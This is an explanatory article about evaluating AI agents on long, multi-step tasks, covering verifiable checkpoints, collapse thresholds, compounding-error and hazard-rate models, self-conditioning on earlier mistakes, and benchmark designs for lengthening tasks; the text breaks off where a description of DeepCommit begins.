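# Testing AI agents on long tasks with verifiable intermediate checkpoints

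## What are checkpoints and collapse thresholds in tests of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that reads an instruction, then repeatedly runs a command or calls a tool, looks at the result, and chooses its next action. Developers test agents by giving them tasks and using a program to check the results. Agents that do well on short tasks often fail when a task needs many steps that depend on one another, and testers want to know at what length this happens and where in the task the work goes wrong. A *checkpoint* is a condition that shows one part of a long task is done and that a program can check. A *collapse threshold* is the range of task lengths over which an agent's success rate falls sharply towards zero.

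### The parts of a test

A language model only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, turns that text into actions by passing commands to the computer. It also returns the output to the model and keeps or shortens the record of earlier steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting. It treats the harness separately because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its practical guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. This broader definition fits test results better because scores always depend on both.

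A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. Agents behave differently from run to run, so testers repeat each task and report the *completion rate*, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the whole task.

The agent works inside an *environment*, typically a sealed-off copy of a computer with its own files, programs and databases. For testing, the important property of an environment is that a program, called the *verifier*, can inspect its state. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying it has booked the flight. The message doesn't prove that the reservation exists, so the verifier checks the database. Where no program can decide, some tests use a second language model with a checklist. A careful tester also runs the verifier on a *reference solution*, which is known to be correct. If the verifier accepts it, the task is solvable and the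 verifier does not reject all correct work.

### One migration, four checkpoints

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, use a software migration as an example of a task whose parts build on one another. Suppose that an online shop stores each customer's name in a single database column and now wants to store given and family names separately. (The shop and its checks are invented.) The agent must first change the database schema, which defines the tables, and then the storage code, which reads and writes them. Next it must change the programming interface, through which other programs request customer data, and finally the client, the application that customers see.

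| Stage | Checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Schema | The customer table has both new columns, and every existing customer's name is correctly divided between them |
| Storage code | A test program saves a new customer through the storage code and reads the same two names back |
| Programming interface | A request for a known customer returns the two names as separate fields |
| Client | A script fills in the sign-up form, and the new customer appears in the database with both names correct |

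None of these conditions depends on how many commands the agent used. One agent may alter the schema with a single command, and another may need thirty after a few mistakes, but both have then reached the same stage of the work. Peng and colleagues therefore want an acceptance condition to mark each stage, rather than a number of turns or tool calls. A check after every tenth action would test different agents at different stages.

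If a run gets the first three stages right but breaks the client, a test that checks only the finished result records a failure, just as it does for a run that never opened the database. A *partial score* is the weighted share of checkpoints that a run passes. For this run, it would be three quarters if all four checkpoints count equally.

A checkpoint in this sense is a yes-or-no question. It differs from a *snapshot*, which is a saved state of the environment, such as a full copy of the shop's code and database taken once the storage code works. A tester can load the snapshot and start an agent directly on the programming interface.

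Papers use "checkpoint" in several senses. In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), checkpoints are callable functions that test the requirements of a task. In *StatePortal* (2026), which is about testing interactive software, a checkpoint is a prepared state from which a test begins, and Peng and colleagues also start their agents "from" checkpoints. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 77 command-line tasks for agents, checkpoints are the moments, every thirty minutes, when the verifier grades a run in progress. Two papers that report "checkpoint results" may therefore have measured different things.

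### What "long" can mean

Testers who call a task long may be referring to the number of actions it requires, the number of stages that a verifier can check separately, the depth of the longest chain of stages in which each needs the one before, the time a run takes, or the amount of earlier history that the model can see. Peng and colleagues list these five measures and show with an example that they can give different results. One hundred renames in a code base are a lot of work, but no rename depends on any other. The renames therefore have one hundred stages and a dependency depth of one, while the shop's migration has four stages and a depth of four.

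Task length can also be measured by the number of actions required. An agent with a command line might do all hundred renames with one script, whereas an agent that must click through a menu needs at least a hundred actions. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's length as the fewest effective actions a perfect agent would need to finish it. In their example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, however many actions a particular agent takes. The definition uses the minimum because the observed number partly reflects the agent's failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated errors can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, and describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes whose only two changes to the outside world were renaming an account and sending a message to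 the wrong person.

An agent can complete a task in fewer actions than the task has stages. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) chained together up to twenty subtasks, each done by calling web services. Successful runs on the twenty-subtask chains needed a median of only 14 calls. By design, few of the subtasks were necessary for later ones, so an efficient agent could skip some of the assigned work.

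Duration depends heavily on how fast the model answers. Li and colleagues measured 141 seconds per step for Hunyuan hy4 and 23 seconds for MiniMax M3. At those speeds, Hunyuan hy4's median of 58 steps to solve a task takes over two hours, while MiniMax M3's median of 218 takes less than an hour and a half. The evaluation organisation METR avoids this problem by basing its "time horizon" on the time a skilled person would need, but two tasks of equal human duration can still differ in stages and in depth.

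Chen and colleagues point out that visible history depends on the model and the harness, not on the task. A harness that summarises old steps aggressively can carry a long task through a short context (the text the model can take in at once). *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separated the effects of task length and visible history on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. The testers let the record of steps grow naturally, compressed it, or padded it with extra text. Success fell as steps were added in all three conditions, and it fell fastest with the compressed record, so reducing the text did not offset the effect of adding steps.

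### The collapse threshold

Wang and colleagues looked for a single threshold, such as thirty steps, beyond which agents fail, and concluded that no universal breaking point exists. They lengthened tasks in four domains by adding subtasks, and they treat the breaking point as a region on the curve of success against task length. Web tasks collapsed after very few additions, while operating-system and database tasks held up at moderate levels for longer. Their curves cover only GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, two models from 2025, so the positions of the breaking points are out of date, but the differences between domains suggest that a threshold found for one kind of work may not apply to another.

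Newer agents differ just as much. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 business tasks in seven simulated environments. It measured a task's size by the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in the tool calls and responses of a successful reference solution, which ranged from 64,000 to about a million. xAI's Grok 4.6 completed 90.0% of the smallest tasks and 52.4% of the largest, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 51.4% and 1.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol had already dropped to 10.5% at 256,000 tokens, but Grok 4.6 declined steadily and did not collapse in the results pooled across environments. Results varied widely between environments. At the largest size, Grok 4.6 still completed 83.3% of the logistics tasks, but no model completed any research or factory tasks.

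An agent's success rate also depends on how many tool calls and how much time it is allowed. Liu and colleagues examined runs that hit an error within the number of tool calls the reference solution had used. With a cutoff at that number, the success rate in these runs was 13.6% on the smallest tasks and 5.3% on the largest. With extra calls equal to half the number of business operations in the reference solution, the rates rose to 70.8% and 27.4%. In the three-hour runs of Li and colleagues, agents found 42% of all solutions after the first hour, and a one-hour limit would have put Hunyuan hy4 ninth instead of fourth.

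A collapse threshold therefore applies to one agent, in one domain, under one budget. It also assumes that the tester changes only the length of the task. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, instead produced a collapse by raising the number of things the agent had to track in a puzzle about moving objects between rooms. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, solved every puzzle with 5 things to track and none with 20 or more, and a finer search put the drop near 14. The drop came near 19 for GPT-4o-mini and near 10 for Llama-3 70B. If longer tasks also contain more objects, a tester could easily mistake this kind of limit for a limit on length.

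Some tests never reach the collapse threshold. Wan and colleagues tested 19 models and found that success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on chains of twenty, or 61% counting the chains that no model passed. This decline was far from a collapse, and twenty loosely connected subtasks were evidently too few to cause one.

### Predicting and diagnosing

Whether a tester should look for the collapse depends on the purpose of the test. Peng and colleagues distinguish deployment benchmarks, which predict how a complete system will perform in use, from diagnostic benchmarks, which are meant to explain a failure. A shop that wants a prediction would give the agent the goal of the migration, its usual tools and a realistic budget, and count how often the client works at the end. To diagnose a failure, it might start the agent from a snapshot with a correct schema and correct storage code,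 then compare the agent's work on the programming interface with its work in runs where it had to build on its own earlier changes.

The two purposes conflict. The many possible causes of failure are hard to separate in a realistic run, while a snapshot can give the agent information that a real user would not have supplied, such as how to divide up the work.

If every run fails, it is clear that nobody should give this migration to these agents, but the result is nearly useless for comparing agents. Wang and colleagues saw the gap between their two models narrow in three of the four domains once the tasks passed the breaking region. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026), the predecessor of the 77-task set, reported a mean pass rate of 6.4% across 17 models and a best of 28.3%. The later version still contains 24 tasks that none of its 15 models solves, and those tasks don't affect a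 ranking by completion rate.

A task may not be hard just because a model scores zero on every attempt. Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails all of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task. A passing reference solution removes only part of this doubt. Wan and colleagues found 18 groups of chained tasks that the reference solution passed but no model ever did. They leave open whether these tasks are truly difficult or whether the instructions omit something that the verifier checks for.

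Intermediate checks can measure some of the progress that a completion rate leaves out. At the largest size in *SkillHorizon*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed none of the finance tasks but met 85.8% of the separate business goals within them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed none of the field-maintenance tasks, but it met 4.6% of their business goals.

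## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

The simplest explanation is that longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose a task has n stages and an agent passes each one with the same probability p. Suppose also that the result at one stage does not affect the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The agent must pass every stage to complete the task, so its completion rate is pⁿ. With p = 0.97, it would complete the online shop's four-stage migration in 89% of runs, but a 50-stage migration in only 22%.

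The same formula gives the length at which the completion rate falls below a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) rounded up to a whole number of stages. For s = 0.5, this is the agent's 50% length.

| Chance of passing a stage (p) | 50% length | Completion at 20 stages | Completion at 100 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 stages | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.97 | 23 stages | 54% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 69 stages | 82% | 37% |

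When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the 50% length. An agent that improves from 0.99 to 0.995 goes from 69 stages to 139. A test of 100 single stages would barely detect this improvement, because the average number of failures would fall from one to half a failure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula and uses it to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. The paper presents the formula as an illustration, because real agents break its assumptions.

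### Repairs and mixed tasks

Agents repair some of their mistakes, for example after a test program prints an error message. If an agent with p = 0.90 fixes half of its errors within the same stage, it leaves 5% of stages wrong instead of 10%, so its effective p is 0.95 and its 50% length doubles from 7 to 14 stages. If it fixes 90% of its errors, its 50% length rises to 69, the same as for an agent that gets 99% of stages right at the first attempt. These two agents would have the same completion rate, although the one that makes fewer mistakes would probably do better on a tight budget.

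Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a completion rate predicted from the average p can be far too low. Suppose half the tasks in a test have easy stages (p = 0.99) and half have hard stages (p = 0.80). The average p is 0.895, which gives a predicted completion rate of 11% over 20 stages. But the agent completes 82% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, so the overall rate is about 41%.

Pooling the two kinds of task can also make the agent appear to become more reliable as it works, although its error rate on each kind stays constant. In the pooled results, 10.5% of runs fail at the first stage, but only 1.3% of the surviving runs fail at the twentieth, because almost all of them are on easy tasks.

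### A half-life for agents

Researchers disagree about how to interpret METR's data, which compare agents' success rates on 170 tasks with the time people need for them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant *hazard rate* fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. The hazard rate is the risk of failing at a given point, among runs that have got that far. On this reading, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time.

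With a constant hazard rate, success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as in radioactive decay. The success rate on a task of duration t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life, the duration at which it succeeds half the time. This is the compounding model with minutes in place of stages. If the duration doubles, the success rate is squared, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks should complete 49% of two-hour tasks.

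The half-life also predicts the length of tasks an agent can complete at higher success rates. The task length for 80% success should be 0.32 times the half-life. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. For 99% success, the predicted ratio is about 1/70, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would reach that rate only on tasks shorter than a minute.

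People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the prediction for 12-hour tasks is about 0.4%, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives the prediction as about 6% because he halves the success rate each time the duration doubles, but a constant hazard rate would square it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that pooling people of different ability could produce the same slow decline, and acknowledged in a footnote that pooling easy and hard tasks could do this to the agents' results.

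Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), in which λ sets the time scale and k describes how the hazard rate changes. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is lower, and rises if k is higher. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate because of these results.

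The revision makes a large difference away from the 50% point. With k = 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard rate. It would complete 84% of six-minute tasks, compared with 93%. Predictions for very high reliability depend even more on the choice of curve. Hamilton's curve and METR's fitted the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% duration under Hamilton's is one-twentieth of that under METR's. He calls these durations "deeply uncertain".

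A falling curve fitted to many tasks does not show that the hazard rate falls within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that tasks with constant or even rising hazard rates can together produce the same curve. The mixture of easy and hard tasks above is a simple example.

Repeated runs on the same task provide some of the missing information. In that mixture, two runs on the same 20-stage task both succeed 33% of the time. If the runs were independent, each with the overall success rate of 41%, both would succeed only 17% of the time. Repeated runs in METR's data also tend to have the same outcome. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs.

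Zhao uses this agreement to estimate whether the hazard rate rises, falls or stays constant during a task. If it stays constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If it falls, the second hour of a long run adds less risk than a second one-hour run would, so a single task must be longer than two hours to match the risk of the two short runs. If it rises, a task shorter than two hours matches that risk. For the strongest models, Zhao's median estimates correspond to a matching task length of about 1.3 hours in METR's first data release and 1.4 hours in the second, which suggests a rising hazard rate. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate.

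This result is far from secure. It assumes that runs on the same task are independent and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, and METR's data cannot confirm either assumption. When Zhao used only the tasks in the second release that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. Zhao also points out that difficulty for agents may grow faster than the time people need, which would produce the same pattern. The paper has a single author, who says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, so it needs independent checking.

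The time a task takes a person may be a poor substitute for the number of stages in it. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks were for 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

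Zhao concludes that resolving the dispute requires testing the same task at several lengths. Checkpoints would help because they record where each run first goes wrong. A tester could then count how many of the runs that reached each stage failed there, instead of inferring this from a curve fitted to results from different tasks.

### Error rates that rise during a run

If the error rate rises during a task, short tests will overestimate success on longer tasks. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time at the first stage, 2% at the second, 3% at the third, and so on. A tester who measured only the first stage would predict that the agent completes 82% of 20-stage tasks and that its completion rate falls below 50% at 69 stages. The agent would actually complete 10% of 20-stage tasks, and its completion rate would fall below 50% at 12 stages.

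Sinha and colleagues looked for such a rise with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

The first tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

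Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately to check whether accuracy itself was falling. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so early mistakes did not count against later turns. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs, but their accuracy dropped when they also had to keep a running total.

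The decline could have come from the growing amount of text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the team rewrote the record of the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct record, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so the amount of text contributed to the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect when the record was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers increased. A tester can run a similar experiment on an agent by starting it from a snapshot that contains correct or faulty earlier work.

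Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it happens because developers train language models largely to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reason is unclear. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes. They also saw only their earlier answers, not their earlier reasoning, which may have reduced the influence of past mistakes. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

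Some simpler remedies had mixed results. Telling models to check their previous total helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner. Qwen3 thinking models made new mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. It would be risky in the shop's migration, where an agent writing the client may need to know how it changed the schema.

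Thinking also increased the amount of work that models could do in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues tested 2025 models to find the largest number of words whose values each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. A model could add the numbers in parallel, so GPT-5's 2,176 additions need not be a chain of 2,176 dependent stages.

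Keeping a running total is also much simpler than most work that people give to agents. There is only one correct next step, and agents get no credit in the main score for correcting an earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They judged this by hand from descriptions of what went wrong, so the estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment with rewritten records.

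### Tests on other models

Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that thinking solves the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check these before producing their own. On competition mathematics, most of the openly available models scored around 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when working from scratch. On one set of problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 41% with one wrong solution and to 30% with two. GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any set, and Gemini 3 Pro at most about four.

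Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their performance. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new attempts were also closer in structure to the faulty solution than attempts made from scratch.

These results don't directly contradict Sinha and colleagues' result for thinking models, even though both teams used Qwen3 models. Cheng and colleagues showed models a complete wrong solution to the problem they were about to solve. Sinha and colleagues showed wrong totals from earlier turns, which a thinking model could largely ignore while it looked up the next number. An agent that retries a stage after a failed attempt is closer to the situation Cheng and colleagues tested.

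*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect in ten frontier and openly available models. Wrong answers in the context caused mistakes on problems the models could otherwise solve, and the models became more likely to repeat failures as they saw more of them. This happened even when the testers picked the wrong answers at random.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that a model's chance of getting an item in a long answer right depended on how many earlier items it had got right. This held for reasoning models too, though the pattern was weaker in coding tasks. The result does not prove that early errors caused later ones, because the models made these errors naturally and a hard problem can cause both.

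In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), only one of three kinds of error became more common as the task went on. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to update a count, process the data and report whether the record's code had appeared before. The count was correct in all 8,000 steps across 20 runs, and errors in processing the data stayed roughly stable. The risk of a first mistake in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

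The model made more errors late in the run partly because the later steps were harder. Some codes reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, which could happen only late in a run, and as the list of old codes grew, the model had more chances to mistake a new code for an old one. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed it no more often in the second half of the run than in the first. The total error rate alone would not have shown this difference. A tester who finds more failures at later checkpoints should therefore first ask whether the later stages are harder.

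In a second experiment, Serval secretly added ten to the model's count at about step 100. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Sinha and colleagues' turn-by-turn scoring would count the later steps as correct, because the model still added one each time. A single mistake can therefore make the final result wrong without making new mistakes more likely. When Serval repeated the correct count before each later message, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

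Extra text can also cause failures even when the task stays the same. Serval placed irrelevant text before every step, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a preprint in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks, but on less than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions. The agents still had the information they needed. They mostly failed because they lost track of the objective and got stuck repeating unproductive actions.

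### Gradual declines and cliffs

If p is constant, the completion rate declines gradually. It takes about 22 times as many stages to fall to 10% as to fall to 90%, whatever the value of p. In the example where the error rate rises by one percentage point per stage, completion falls below 90% at 5 stages and below 10% at 21, a ratio of only about four.

With a cliff, an agent completes nearly every task up to some length and almost none beyond it. This can happen when the agent runs out of context or budget, or can't keep track of any more objects. Success on the web tasks of Wang and colleagues collapsed after a few added subtasks, which is closer to this pattern, although a score that counts only finished tasks can also make a gradual decline look abrupt.

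A quick check for a constant p is whether doubling the number of stages squares the completion rate. Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which provides data for such a check, tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task and compared three shapes of decline. The compounding formula fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance held up and then dropped at a threshold.

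One of the tasks required an agent to follow a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect one link at a time. Five of the nine models had these completion rates:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
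| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-step tasks. With a constant per-step success rate p, it should have completed about 76% of the sixteen-step tasks, but it completed only 13%. GPT-4o-mini's drop from 100% at four steps to 20% at eight also looks abrupt rather than gradual. The apparent improvement of Qwen2.5-7B on longer tasks is probably noise. Every percentage in the table is consistent with as few as 15 runs, so a few lucky runs could make a large difference.

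Mittal also found that the type of dependence affected how fast success fell. It fell fastest when models had to apply a series of edits to a short piece of text, because one wrong edit spoiled everything that followed. It fell most slowly when the strongest models only had to track the latest value of one variable.

Accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This could mean that models make new mistakes more often as a run goes on, but they rarely recovered from a mistake, so some of the drop may come from earlier errors carried forward.

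The study is weak evidence about current agents because its models are old, its tasks are artificial, and its text does not fully match its results. The text states that eight of the nine models were at or near a perfect score on the two-step tool task, but the table shows seven. The other two, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Llama-3.2-1B, scored 20% and zero.

A more serious problem is that Mittal's projections to longer tasks don't match the formula they are said to come from. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and says the compounding formula then predicts 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models could produce a slower decline, as in the mixture of easy and hard tasks, but Mittal says the projections use the average reliability. Testers should not use these projections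 to decide how long a task needs to be.

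## How can a task be made longer without changing what it tests?

To measure how success changes with length, testers need versions of a task that differ only in length. These are hard to make because a longer task often requires new skills, includes harder stages or has more objects to track, and any of these could explain a drop in success. Testers can extend a short task step by step, reconstruct a sequence of changes from a real project's history, or write a whole workflow by hand.

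### Extending a short task

HORIZON, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, extends short tasks in two ways. In its formulas, H\* is the minimum number of actions a task requires. A tester can find this number from an expert's demonstration, a solver program or a formal description of the task.

*Depth extension* inserts new steps between existing ones. The version at extension level s then needs

H\*(s) = H\*(base) + Δ(s)

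actions, where Δ(s) is the number of added actions and grows with every level. In HORIZON's operating-system tasks, each level typically adds one or two permission checks. In its database tasks, a level may add two or three filtering operations.

*Breadth extension* joins s separate tasks into one assignment, which needs

H\*(s) = H₁\* + H₂\* + … + Hₛ\* + ε(s)

actions. The term ε(s) is zero or more and covers the work of managing several goals, such as checking that a robot has not knocked over one object while stacking others. One of HORIZON's web tasks asks what customers think of a brush, what the latest cancelled order cost, and what the latest pending order cost.

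To add breadth to the online shop's migration, the tester could include a new discount rule and a correction to the delivery page. The assignment grows, but its longest chain of dependent stages still has four stages. To add depth, the tester could make the API reject requests that lack a key, so that the agent must register the client and obtain one. The chain then has five stages, because the client cannot save a customer until the registration works.

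On the project website, Wang and colleagues require that a perfect agent cannot skip any step added by depth extension. This is hard to enforce, even in their own example. The agent must make a file read-only before making it writable, but the file ends up writable whether or not it was ever read-only, so a verifier that inspects only the final state would miss the skipped step. The tester needs a checkpoint during the run, or a later stage that fails without the added step.

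*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for command-line tasks. A model writes the task in segments and carries out each segment in the real environment before writing the next. The pipeline then replays the reference solution in a fresh environment, and each segment has checks that should fail if its key step is missing. In the shop, the tester would delete the registration from the reference solution and confirm that the client's checkpoint fails. Breadth extension does not protect against skippable subtasks like those in Wan and colleagues' work.

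Adding a step can change what the task tests, even if the step is necessary. The original migration did not involve keys, so a lower success rate on the five-stage version might only show that the agent handles keys badly. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by generating long and short tasks from the same business rules. Their software can lengthen a chain of obligations, combine several results in one later stage, or make late work depend on early evidence. It then runs a reference solution to confirm that the larger task can still be completed.

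*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) also extends tasks under a fixed goal, but some of its extensions are "method upgrades" that require substantially redesigning the original approach. These upgrades are useful for producing harder tasks but poorly suited to studying length, because an agent that fails the longer version may simply be unable to use the new method.

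### What HORIZON found

Besides measuring success, Wang and colleagues had a language model label the causes of failure in 3,132 recorded runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Domain | Extension | Levels | Labelled runs | Successful | Failures labelled as planning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Breadth | 1–4 | 767 | 24% | 75% |
| Operating system | Depth | 1–8 | 2,146 | 40% | 37% |
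| Database | Depth | 1–8 | 84 | 37% | 79% |
| Robot arms | Breadth | 1–5 | 135 | 42% | 95% |

The success rates in the table pool short and long tasks, so they can't be used to rank the domains by difficulty. According to Wang and colleagues, success in every domain was fairly stable or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. With the robot arms, even a small increase in task length caused a steep fall. The GPT-5 agent's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

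The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of what each point on its success curves measures. In one, the task set at each level contains all the tasks from the level below, plus longer ones. In the other, each point covers only tasks at the same level. Suppose every level adds the same number of tasks, and an agent completes all of the first group, half of the second and none of the third. Its scores are 100%, 50% and 0% if each group is scored separately, but 100%, 75% and 50% if each level includes the tasks below it. The nested scores hide the agent's failure on every task in the third group.

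The robot results are consistent with each level having its own set of tasks. Every reported rate is a multiple of 1/27, as it would be if each level had nine tasks and the agent attempted each one three times. Five such levels would make 135 runs, the number in the table. Nested sets would grow from level to level. The other three domains can't be checked this way. If their sets are nested, their curves may understate how badly the agents did on the longest tasks.

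The web agents may have collapsed earlier partly because each level adds more work in the web domain than in the operating-system domain. A web level adds a whole task. If each task needed eight actions, like the headphone purchase, joining three would require at least 24. Going from level 1 to level 8 in the operating-system domain would typically add only 7 to 14 actions.

Wang and colleagues also use the symbol s inconsistently. They define it as the largest number of decision points on any path through a task, so s is 1 for a purely sequential task of any length, but in their experiments inserting sequential steps raises s. It is safer to read s as the number of the extension level.

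The agents also worked in different ways. The database agent divided its work between components that selected tables, broke up the question and corrected errors. For the robot arms, the model received the positions of the objects and wrote a complete plan in one answer. A person then judged the result in simulation. The model could not check the scene after each movement, so this tested planning more than long interaction.

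For the web and operating-system domains, Wang and colleagues kept only short tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run. This ensures that the short tasks are solvable. But if the model completed some of them by luck, part of the drop at longer lengths is only a return to its usual success rate. The selection also favours GPT-5-mini over Claude 4 Sonnet at the shortest length.

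The failure labels use seven categories. Four describe problems that arise during a run:

- The environment changes or behaves unexpectedly, or the agent does not notice that it has changed.
- The instruction is unclear, or the agent understands only part of it.
- The agent makes a bad plan or chooses the wrong action.
- The agent builds on an earlier mistake.

The other three concern the agent's design. The agent may treat a false assumption as fact, lose information that no longer fits in its memory, or ignore an earlier constraint still in its context. Wang and colleagues call the last of these "catastrophic forgetting".

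Two experts labelled the same 40 failures and reached a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model and one human annotator reached 0.84, also on 40 failures. Because the two experts agreed less well with each other, the model's agreement with one person is weak support for the labels.

Planning errors were the largest category for both models, accounting for 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Memory limits accounted for 18% and 2%, respectively. The model that classified the failures attributed only 0.1% of those in the operating-system domain, and none elsewhere, to the accumulation of earlier mistakes. Early mistakes may still have contributed to more failures, because the model had to choose one primary cause for each and could count a bad plan that spoiled everything after it as a planning error.

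Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Their published breakdown groups failures by domain and model, not by length, so it cannot show such a shift. One chart also labels the models GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although its success rates match those given elsewhere for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Mining a project's history

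Software projects already contain long sequences of work in which later changes build on earlier ones. Developers save each set of changes as a *commit*, but commits vary too much in size to serve as stages, since one may correct a typo and the next may add a major feature. A release is too large because it can bundle hundreds of commits. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate unit, the *milestone*, a group of commits that together achieve one functional goal. Its software, DeepCommit, arranges milestones in a dependency graph without loops, in which arrows run from each milestone to those that depend on it.

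DeepCommit builds the graph as follows:

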